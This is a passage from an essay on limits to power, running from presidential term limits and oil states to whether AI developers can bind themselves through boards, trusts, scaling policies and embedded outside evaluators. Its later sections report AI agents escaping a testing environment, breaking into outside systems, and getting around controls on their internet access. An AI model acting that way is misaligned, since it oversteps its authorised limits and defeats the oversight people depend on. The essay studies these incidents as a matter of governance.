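George Washington's example of leaving office after two terms became a custom that other people enforced. When Ulysses Grant's supporters talked of a third term in 1875, the House of Representatives voted 233 to 18 to condemn the idea. Grant sought the Republican nomination in 1880 and lost. Voters broke the custom in 1940, when much of Europe was at war, by giving Franklin Roosevelt a third term. A constitutional amendment in 1951 turned the custom into law by barring anyone from winning more than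 two presidential elections.

*The Twice and Future President* (Mulholland, 2025) reports that Donald Trump's company has sold "Trump 2028" merchandise and that he has suggested he is open to a third term. To repeal the limit, he would need three quarters of the states to agree, a requirement Bukele did not face.

### How long constitutions last

A ruler can also escape a limit by replacing the whole constitution. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of national constitutions last more than 19 years. If the risk were constant, a constitution would have about a 3.6 per cent chance of ending each year.

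*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) described ambitious leaders as one of the main threats to constitutions, and found that wars and other crises also destabilise them. Constitutions tended to last longer if many groups had helped to adopt them and if they were specific and easy to amend. The findings on broad participation and specificity fit Weingast's account of how citizens coordinate around a clear rule. Groups that helped to write a constitution also have something in it to defend.

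Ginsburg and Melton attribute the survival of Norway's 1814 constitution largely to how easily it can be amended, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). Of about 900 national constitutions ever adopted, only 14 had lasted 100 years.

But a constitution can survive without its limits. El Salvador's 1983 constitution counts as a survivor because it is still in force, even though its ban on re-election is gone. If a constitution is easy to amend, a president who would otherwise replace it may keep it and amend it to get what he wants.

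### Rights with an organisation behind them

A government may also obey some parts of its constitution and ignore others. Chilton and Versteeg (2016), in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, studied six political rights in 186 countries. Countries whose constitutions protected rights that people exercise through organisations, such as the right to form a union or a political party, tended to respect those rights more in practice. They found no such link for rights that people exercise alone, such as free speech.

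Their explanation is that a union or party already has members, money and leaders who lose if the government bans it. If challenging an unlawful ban in court costs £50,000, a union with 100,000 members can pay for it with 50p from each. A man fined £200 for insulting a minister would lose money by suing, even if he were certain to win. His neighbours benefit from free speech too, but each would rather let someone else pay.

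In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Chilton and Versteeg extend the argument to religious freedom, because religious groups are also well organised. They accept that even strong groups may fail against a government determined to repress them, and they think constitutional rights mostly slow such a government down. De Jasay made a similar point when he compared constitutional limits to a chastity belt.

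Countries with powerful unions may be the ones that put union rights in their constitutions, and those unions might have protected themselves without constitutional rights. Chilton and Versteeg tried to reduce this problem statistically, but they concede in a post on the law blog Summary, Judgment that their regressions cannot establish cause and effect. They also did case studies and found that organisations did use constitutions to their advantage.

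### Would these rulers have obeyed anyway?

*The comparative constitutional compliance database* (Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, 2023) compares constitutional promises with what governments did in 175 countries between 1900 and 2020. It covers 14 rules, including property rights, independent courts and the ban on torture. A country scores 1 for a promise it keeps, 0 for a promise it breaks and 0.5 if its constitution contains no such promise. If these scores were simply averaged, a country that promised nothing would score the same as one that promised everything and kept half of its promises.

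Compliance rose sharply around 1990, as the Cold War ended. Democracies complied more than other governments, and military dictatorships complied least. Compliance was also higher where the constitution allowed someone to dismiss the head of state or government for violating it. North and Weingast would expect this, but a parliament strong enough to obtain such a clause might have been able to restrain the government without it.

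In *Can new constitutions tighten the reins?*, Metelska-Szaniawska, Gutmann and Voigt followed countries over time and found that compliance improved after they adopted new constitutions, even though these tended to impose more limits on the government. Amendments had no significant effect. New constitutions often follow the fall of a regime, so better rulers or stronger opponents may explain the improvement. If the wording alone were responsible, we would expect amendments to help too.

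This problem affects term limits less, because many countries have them even though their rulers do not want to leave office. Outside the strongest democracies, about half of the presidents who reached their limits tried to stay. These attempts also count against de Jasay's claim that formal limits are irrelevant, since the presidents would not have put so much effort into changing rules that made no difference.

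But De Jasay was right that a ruler who controls the legislature and the courts can usually get the rules changed. Limits fixed in advance did not prevent this, even when the constitution prohibited amending them, as in Niger and El Salvador. The evidence on term limits best fits the view that limits hold when others are able and willing to punish a breach.

Like Weingast's game, this view could fit almost any history unless it is tested against evidence from before the outcome, such as Bolivia's referendum or the strength of a country's unions. Such evidence gives it modest support, because few presidents have faced a public vote showing how many people opposed them before trying to stay in office.

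## What happens when a government stops needing its taxpayers and officials?

Evo Morales lost the presidency of Bolivia after his police mutinied, and William III kept returning to Parliament because he needed money for a war. Both men depended on people who could refuse them. A ruler with another source of income, or with police who could not mutiny, would have less reason to keep within limits. Oil states offer a partial test of this, because many can fund a government while taxing their people very little.

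### Oil and democracy

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from sources such as oil, not from taxing its people. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that such a government can bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents without raising the money from its citizens.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He measured reliance on oil as fuel exports divided by GDP, and scored democracy from 0 to 10. He allowed for differences in income, religion, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich democracies) and the country's own democracy score five years earlier. He estimated that a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait scored 1.5 points lower because of it. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food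 and other farm products did not. We would expect this if the effect comes from the government's own income, since the money from farm exports goes mostly to private people.

The estimated effect was largest in poor countries. The table shows what Ross's model predicts for a country of 20 million people that discovers oil and starts exporting $10 billion of it a year.

| Yearly income per person before the discovery | Change in democracy score after five years |
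| --- | --- |
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

Low taxes seem to be only part of the explanation. When Ross accounted for the share of each government's revenue that came from taxing people and companies, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 per cent. Oil money also lets a government buy support and pay for more police, and Ross suggested that oil-based growth may not bring the social changes that usually help democracy.

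Oil countries may also differ from others in ways that nobody has measured. Ross mentioned in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects, a method that sets aside lasting differences between countries and looks at how each one changes over time. Haber and Menaldo (2011) focused their objection on this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*. They used records going back to 1800 to examine 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in only eight of them and to rise in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

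Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that we cannot judge the effect of oil by looking only at countries that have it. Suppose the average democracy score of oil states rises from 20 to 30 out of 100, while that of other countries rises from 30 to 60. A researcher who looks only at the oil states will see progress and may conclude that oil did no harm, even though the gap between the two groups has grown from 10 points to 30.

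Haber and Menaldo had also compared 163 countries in a way that avoids this mistake, and still found no harm from oil. Andersen and Ross thought the long history was misleading, because no country produced even $100 of oil per person a year before 1918, and foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. They cite an estimate that governments' share of the profit rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. They reran the comparison, allowing the effect of oil to change in the early 1980s, and found that oil had held democracy back since then. Oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries between 1940 and 1980, but less than half as often after 1980.

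The timing supports the theory, because oil began to matter when governments got the money. But Andersen and Ross admit they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause. The size of the effect also depends on when they assume the change happened. A large rise in oil income (about $2,600 per person) lowers a country's score over five years by one point out of 100 if they date the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they date it to 1984.

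Later researchers disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. Lall reanalysed the data with a better method for filling in missing figures, and his results supported Andersen and Ross. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect. Smith and Waldner think the harm is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin America's oil producers became democratic after the early 1980s, and so did Indonesia and Mexico at the end of the century.

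Ross narrowed his claim. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), he argued that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, and he and Andersen accept that, on average, it has no effect on countries that are already democracies. This narrower claim seems fairly well supported for the period since the 1970s, at least in the Gulf.

The Shah of Iran, however, lost power despite his oil income. Oil workers went on strike in late 1978, which cut off much of his revenue, and in February 1979 his army declared itself neutral. Oil had freed him from needing taxpayers, but he still needed people to pump the oil and obey his orders.

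### Tax collectors in Kananga

Comparisons between countries can't easily separate the effect of taxes from the effects of other differences. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, used an experiment in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A lottery decided which of its 356 neighbourhoods the provincial government would try to tax. In those neighbourhoods, 11.6 per cent of owners paid the property tax, compared with 0.1 per cent in the rest.

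The campaign also made people more likely to attend a public meeting held by the government or send in an evaluation of its work. The share who did so rose by about 5 percentage points, or 31 per cent, which implies a rise from roughly 16 to 21 per cent. Taking part cost the average person about a day's household income, and people in the taxed neighbourhoods spent 43 per cent more on it than people elsewhere.

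This is good evidence that a government can provoke demands by asking for money. But only about one owner in nine paid, so being asked may have mattered as much as paying. People in the taxed neighbourhoods also came to believe that the government had more revenue and wasted less of it. Some may have gone to the meetings because they thought there was more money to argue over. If so, people might also make demands of a government that had grown rich without taxing them.

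For most residents, this was the first formal tax the state had asked them to pay. The research centre ICTD points out that the experiment therefore doesn't show how people respond to further taxes. It also doesn't show what people who are used to paying taxes would do if the government stopped asking for them, which is closer to what might happen with AI.

Weigel measured what citizens did, but a government may ignore them. Ross quotes John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, who saw little evidence that taxation there had ever led people to demand that their governments account for the money. According to Waterbury, heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy.

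### How AI could go further than oil

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments treat their citizens tolerably well partly because of elections, but perhaps more because governments need them. Citizens do the work that produces tax revenue and serve as soldiers, police and officials. If AI did most of these jobs, a government would get much of its money from AI profits and would have less reason to educate people or listen to them. The paper compares such a government to a rentier state.

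Nobody would have to plan this. A country that kept human officials and soldiers might fall behind a rival that replaced them with AI. An AI system that its owners can control does not take bribes or build a following of its own, so ministers could have sensible reasons for each replacement. Together, these replacements would produce a government that could manage without most of the public.

Kulveit and colleagues think people might still live comfortably, with less crime and better public services, while losing their influence over the state. In a worse case, they could lose their basic freedoms too. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have shared a good deal of oil money with their citizens while giving them little say in how the country is run. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia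 and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments do not need them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, and it makes the outlook sound worse than the history of oil suggests.

### Soldiers and clerks who can refuse

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, argued in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that needing the cooperation of people such as soldiers and officials limits what leaders can do. Launching a coup, invading a country or running a company like Amazon takes many people. Hadshar expects AI to remove that limit, so that a small group could carry out projects that most people would refuse to join.

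AI could have this effect without replacing every soldier. Suppose a ruler has 20,000 soldiers, and 4,000 of them would obey an order to stop a lawful election. That is too few if the job takes 10,000, but if machines do most of the work and he needs only 2,000, he can pick them from those 4,000. Each soldier who refuses also matters less, because a machine can take over his duties.

The same applies to civilian officials. Kulveit and colleagues note that clerks, police officers and judges use their own judgement when they apply the law. A clerk who thinks an order is illegal can delay it, ask for it in writing or tell a journalist, but an AI system might do none of these things.

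Its designers could also build it to refuse unlawful orders. It might then refuse them more reliably than a frightened clerk would, but someone would have to decide which orders were unlawful and prevent the ruler from changing the system's instructions. De Jasay's question about enforcement would then apply to the system's makers, as it did to the king's officers.

Much depends on how quickly governments stop needing people. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could pack a century of technological progress into a decade, while elections and courts kept to their usual timetables. If governments' need for people declined over fifty years, citizens would have a dozen elections in which to demand new protections while they still had some leverage, but if it declined over five, they might have only one. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore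 want countries to act early, for example by ensuring that many different groups have access to the most capable systems.

### Votes, courts and property

People who do not work can still have influence. Pensioners cannot strike and usually pay less tax than workers, but democratic governments find it very hard to cut pensions because pensioners vote. This is a strong objection to the idea that political power depends on labour.

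But pensioners' votes, like everyone else's, matter because officials count them honestly and soldiers would probably not help a government ignore the result. The objection is therefore convincing if AI replaces only workers such as accountants and drivers, but less convincing if it also replaces the people who run elections and guard parliament.

Qureshi doubted that voters in a country like the United States would let anyone take back rights that earlier generations had spent decades winning. Hadshar agreed that Americans would probably keep the vote, but she worried that it would matter less. In her example, parties use biased AI systems to choose candidates, the candidates compete to offer the most generous handouts, and a small group decides foreign policy and investment. This could happen, but several things would have to go wrong together, and voters would have to care about little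 besides the handouts.

Norway, a more encouraging example, was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969. By 1995 its fuel exports were worth 13 per cent of GDP, yet Ross could see no damage to its democracy, or to those of Britain and the United States. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names both Botswana and Norway as countries that handled their resources well. Botswana relied on non-fuel minerals more than any other country on Ross's list. It has held regular elections since independence in 1966, and its ruling party left office after losing one in 2024. Smith and Waldner also find that the effect of oil depends on a country's political institutions and on which groups support its government.

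These cases suggest that a country is much safer if it has a working democracy before the money arrives. But none of these governments could manage entirely without its people. Norwegians still pay high taxes, and their government needs them to staff its army, hospitals and courts.

Property could also give people some independence. If millions of citizens owned shares in AI companies, they would have an income that did not come from the government and a reason to defend the courts that protected it. But a government that controlled the courts could take the shares. Labour is harder to take, and Hadshar calls it a "nonseizable" good because a ruler can lock up a worker but cannot confiscate his ability to work. People would lose that protection if their work became worthless.

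### What governments could tax instead

Most rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, worked out what would happen to this revenue if machines did more of the work. As Irwin and colleagues give their formula, the most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP, is

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software, and ε measures how much people reduce their taxed work when the tax rises. The table uses an ε of 0.5.

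| Share of income going to capital | Most that labour taxes can raise (share of GDP) |
| --- | --- |
| 40% | 46% |
| 70% | 26% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 1% |

The top row is close to the United States today, where workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Few governments try to collect as much tax as they can, so they could lose some of this tax base and make up the revenue by raising rates. In the bottom two rows, no tax on wages could pay for a modern government.

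Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving to taxes on consumption, which anyone who buys things pays, whatever the source of their income. They also consider an extreme case where AI systems use most of the economy's resources for purposes that involve no human consumption. A government would then have to tax the AI capital itself. They compare this to harvesting, because taking too much now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best rate is about 4 per cent a year.

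These taxes could pay for a government, but they would not necessarily give citizens any power over it. Suppose a government pays everyone £20,000 a year and takes back £4,000 through a tax on what they buy. A merchant who bargained with a king had money of his own to hide, but these citizens cannot threaten to withhold the £4,000, because the government can stop paying them the £20,000.

Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax. AI companies measure the use of their language models in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and often charge by the token. Under the tax, a company would owe the government a percentage of its token sales. The tax would apply only to final use, so a business that used AI to make something else would not pay it. The companies whose computers run the models would check the number of tokens. The money would go to the country where people used the AI, which would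 help poorer countries that have no large AI companies.

Irwin and colleagues hope that a token tax would help prevent the disempowerment of citizens, and want governments to adopt it before they lose the incentive to do so. The revenue could pay for schools or support people who have lost their jobs. But the tax could also make a government more like a rentier state, because the money would come from a few companies. Those companies might then gain the leverage that taxpayers had lost, especially if they could move their profits abroad, as Irwin and colleagues say multinational firms already do.

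Who owns the capital may matter more than which tax a government chooses. Korinek and Lockwood discuss sovereign wealth funds, through which a government invests on the public's behalf, and "universal basic capital", which would give each citizen a share of AI companies. They treat both mainly as insurance that would spread the gains if AI made capital much more valuable. The two differ politically, because a large fund gives the government an income that does not depend on taxpayers, much like an oil state's, while universal basic capital gives citizens an income that does not depend on the government.

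### Which parts are forecasts

The argument that citizens will lose their leverage depends on several predictions. AI would have to do most valuable work, including physical work. Korinek and Lockwood say this is "not a certainty", partly because people may still want some things from other people. Irwin and colleagues also do not assume that mass unemployment is inevitable. Governments would have to find a way to collect money from AI and be willing to let it replace soldiers and officials. They would also have to treat people worse once they needed them less. The main historical evidence for this last prediction comes from oil-producing countries, and more of it concerns dictatorships that survived than democracies that collapsed.

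People can check most of these predictions as events unfold. If AI is replacing labour across the economy, workers' share of national income should fall well below 60 per cent, where it has stayed in the United States, and governments should get a shrinking share of their revenue from wages. Young workers may provide an early sign. Irwin and colleagues cite 2025 research that found young workers were already losing ground in jobs exposed to AI, while experienced workers were not.

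Figures for the whole economy might not show the change that matters most for limits on government. An army and a civil service employ a small part of the workforce, so a government could replace many of the people able to refuse its orders while most citizens still had jobs and paid tax. Better signs would be how many people it needs to run an election, police a protest or collect a tax, and whether the law still requires a person to approve an arrest or the use of force. A strike by officials would be especially informative, because the government would have to negotiate if it still needed them but could wait if AI could do their work.

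## Can AI developers bind themselves?

The companies building these AI systems have also promised to restrain themselves. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both published rules for their own conduct. Each decides what its own rules mean and when to change them. Charles II had much the same freedom over his promises to the bankers, but companies are weaker than kings in several ways.

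### How a company differs from a king

Unlike a government, a company has no army and can't tax anyone, and its customers can move to a rival. It also has courts above it, which may be the most important difference. De Jasay's argument concerns a body with no enforcer above it, but a company can give outsiders legal rights that it can't take back. For example, it could hand £1 billion to a trustee, who would give the money to charity if the company ever released a model that an outside panel had rejected. Charles II's bankers could not get a commitment this strong from him. Since companies have this option, one that makes only promises it can withdraw has chosen not to bind itself.

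Competition lets dissatisfied customers leave, but it also means a company that delays a new model for safety reasons may lose customers to a rival that did not wait.

Very capable AI could reduce some of these differences. A company whose systems were far better than anyone else's would have no serious rivals, and its customers would find it hard to leave. If AI did most of the company's research, employees who threatened to resign would have less influence. AI might also help the company win lawsuits, find loopholes and sway public opinion. But the government could still send police into the company's data centers, unless it had come to depend on the company too heavily to do so. A company's rivals and employees would therefore probably lose their power to restrain it before the state did.

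### The case for an outside board

In January 2026 Anthropic published a revised "constitution" for Claude, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), the Stanford political economist Andy Hall praises the document but denies that it is a constitution. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and could retrain Claude at any time to hold different values.

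Hall compares Anthropic to Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century Prussian king who believed in religious tolerance and a free press. Frederick's beliefs did not bind later kings, and a new chief executive or new shareholders could likewise abandon Anthropic's values. Hall thinks OpenAI's and Google's published principles have the same weakness, though he gives OpenAI some credit for not calling its document a constitution.

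As a first step, Hall proposes that Anthropic set up an outside board of five to seven people to watch for an emerging dictatorship, whether by a company, a government or an AI system. A contract would guarantee the board access to safety tests and internal deliberations. The board could delay the release of any model by 90 days while independent experts reviewed it. A petition from employees could also trigger a delay. Eventually, Hall wants outsiders to approve the most capable models and have a say in any change to the rules. He suggests that if Anthropic fears falling behind, it promise to accept these limits once OpenAI and Google DeepMind do.

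Hall thinks the enforcer need not be a government, and he gives the example of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online posts. (He discloses that he earns consulting income from Meta.) A contract offers a way around de Jasay's problem because a court can enforce it. But someone must be willing to sue, and the company must not be able to choose friendly board members or end the contract when it likes.

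A power to delay releases would also do nothing about dangers that arise before release. In July 2026, AI agents running on unreleased, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point about safety tests, which outsiders had often run only on a finished model shortly before its release. An outside board would also need some authority over training and internal use.

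The companies have their own reasons for keeping control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. OpenAI puts more weight on spreading the technology. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who argued that the world would be safer with power "broadly distributed". They compared this to making cars safe through better roads and seat belt laws instead of stopping people from driving. Wide access may well prevent one company from keeping all the benefits, but a customer who rents access to a model has little power over the company that can switch it off.

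### OpenAI's board and its employees

OpenAI's founders worried about how to restrain each other almost from the start. During negotiations over a new structure for the organisation in 2017, Elon Musk wanted to hold a majority of the shares and be chief executive, according to OpenAI's later account. In an email that Hall quotes, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told him it was "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator". Musk left the board in 2018. The email did not bind anyone, but his co-founders could refuse him because he did not yet control the organisation and needed them to build it.

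OpenAI kept a nonprofit in charge of its business, and the nonprofit's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. It dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter saying they might leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

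The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so the dismissal threatened to cost them a lot of money. Like the landowners in Stasavage's parliaments, the employees could enforce a limit but had a reason not to. Weingast's theory requires a breach that everyone can recognise, but the board never clearly explained what Altman had done wrong, and even the employees could not tell which rule he was supposed to have broken.

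The board may have been mistaken, in which case the employees were a useful check on it. But the episode shows that a legal power to remove a chief executive may be of little use if the people he works with want to keep him. It also shows how much power employees had while the company could not replace them.

### The limit that OpenAI could not remove alone

When OpenAI began taking investors' money in 2019, it capped their profits. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the business. In late 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to remove the cap and end the nonprofit's control. It dropped the second part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. In October 2025 it completed the revised plan, which abolished the cap. The nonprofit,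 now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the right to appoint the company's directors.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had investigated OpenAI's plans for a year and a half. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said he had secured concessions to protect the charity's assets, prioritize safety and keep OpenAI in California.

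This is the clearest case of a limit that a developer could not undo by itself. OpenAI accepted the limit by registering as a charity in 2015, when it had no product and no investors. Ten years later it had strong reasons to escape the limit, but officials it had not appointed could still object. They preserved the nonprofit's formal control but not the cap on profits. That control may be weaker than it sounds, because nearly the same people initially sat on the boards of the foundation and the company.

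### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to build an outside check into its own structure. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with no financial stake in the company who can choose and remove some of its directors. The number they could choose was to grow over time. According to Anthropic, Trust-appointed directors became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the head of a drug company, joined.

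Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It describes this as a failsafe for the shareholders and calls the Trust a modest experiment. The majority required grows over time. If it rose from 75 to 85 per cent, for example, shareholders with just over 15 per cent of the votes could block a change, instead of needing just over 25 per cent. The Trust's safety therefore depends partly on who owns the shares, which could change if shares were sold to the public.

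A critic's post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, also notes that the agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The critic could not work out what this meant in practice, but the arrangement is odd if its purpose is to protect the public from the company and its shareholders.

The title of that post now seems too strong, since the trustees have chosen most of the board and a board can dismiss the chief executive. But OpenAI's directors also had that power in 2023. The trustees' lack of a financial stake makes them hard to tempt, but it also gives them little leverage of their own in a dispute. We will not know how strong the Trust is until it opposes something that Anthropic's managers, investors and staff all want.

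### The pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy in which it pledged to temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. The new policy includes a weaker commitment to pause, which does not apply if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

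A company might want to drop such a pledge because pausing could lose it a lot of money and do little to reduce the risk. Suppose two developers each earn £20 billion a year, and each creates a 1 per cent chance of a disaster by training its next model without proper safeguards. If one stops for a year, it loses a quarter of its customers and £5 billion, and the total risk falls only from about 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If the other uses the new customers' money to move faster, the risk may hardly fall at all. Anthropic argues in its policy that pausing alone could make the world "less safe", in a passage quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026).

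If both companies paused, neither would lose customers to the other and the risk from both would fall. Each might therefore keep a promise to pause for as long as the other did, provided it could check that the other was still paused. Hall's suggestion of conditional commitments relies on the same reasoning.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, defends the change. It points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It also admits that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was tying itself to the mast like Ulysses. On this account, Anthropic did not break its word, but the pledge never bound the company either. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto.

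Anthropic may have been right that the old rule was bad, though outsiders have as much trouble judging this as judging whether a government was right to loosen a fiscal rule. But competition was already expected in 2023, and it was one of the pressures the pledge was supposed to resist. Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy in the three months between version 3.0 and 26 May 2026.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks, which lawmakers in California and New York then drew on. But he thinks Anthropic has now basically given up on firm commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and review by outsiders, which seem to have replaced those commitments. These are mostly promises to tell people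 about danger, which are easier to check than a promise to stop.

### Pauses that nobody ordered

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work anyway. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its latest models' training for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's own models had broken into outside systems during tests. According to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

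In September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around controls on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. The Associated Press reported that the company had promised to resume only when it was confident in its new safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

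These pauses are the best evidence that AI companies can restrain themselves. Both companies stopped for safety reasons, even though training time is expensive and neither could be sure that its rivals would wait.

But some of this may have been self-interest. A company whose agents keep breaking into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and lost customers, so it may save money by stopping until it has fixed the problem, just as a government may gain by keeping taxes low. The pauses also followed incidents, some of them public, so they are weaker evidence of whether a company would stop because of a danger that only its own staff could see.

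No outsider could have extended any of these pauses. The companies decided when each would start, what it would cover and when it was safe to resume. Like George Washington's restraint in 1783, the pauses depended on what the people in charge wanted.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Developers need a way to check what their rivals are doing if they are to make pauses conditional on each other. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give "employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators, who would work inside the company and report incidents. He compared them to bank supervisors and said that Anthropic would admit them whatever its rivals did. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

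The idea built on work from February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes this work.

The new promises led to hard bargaining. Both companies at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic later became more flexible, and by 15 October METR staff were working inside the company. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table shows the largest known differences between two of these arrangements.

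| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model design | Staff messages on Slack, and unsupervised contact with most employees |
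| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential details but not of a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They also cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships,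 and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

The restrictions on employees matter because staff often know where to look. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says that the three broke its rules on sensitive information, and it disputes Balesni and Korbak's account in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even a fair dismissal can discourage others from helping, as the robbers' reprisals did in Cason and Mui's experiment.

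Anthropic's terms are better, but they do not give METR any power to stop Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, some of them have close social ties to staff at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms, which at least give METR a right to publish and to challenge redactions in public. Anthropic could still end the arrangement, but people would notice if METR's staff had to leave the building, and many would wonder what they had found.

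Evaluators who depend on the company for money would have more reason to keep quiet. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer they have other significant business with.

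Even a fully independent evaluator can only report its findings. As with Brazil's audits and Europe's fiscal councils, METR's reports will restrain Anthropic only if customers, employees, courts, officials or others are willing to act on them.

### What a public promise is worth in court

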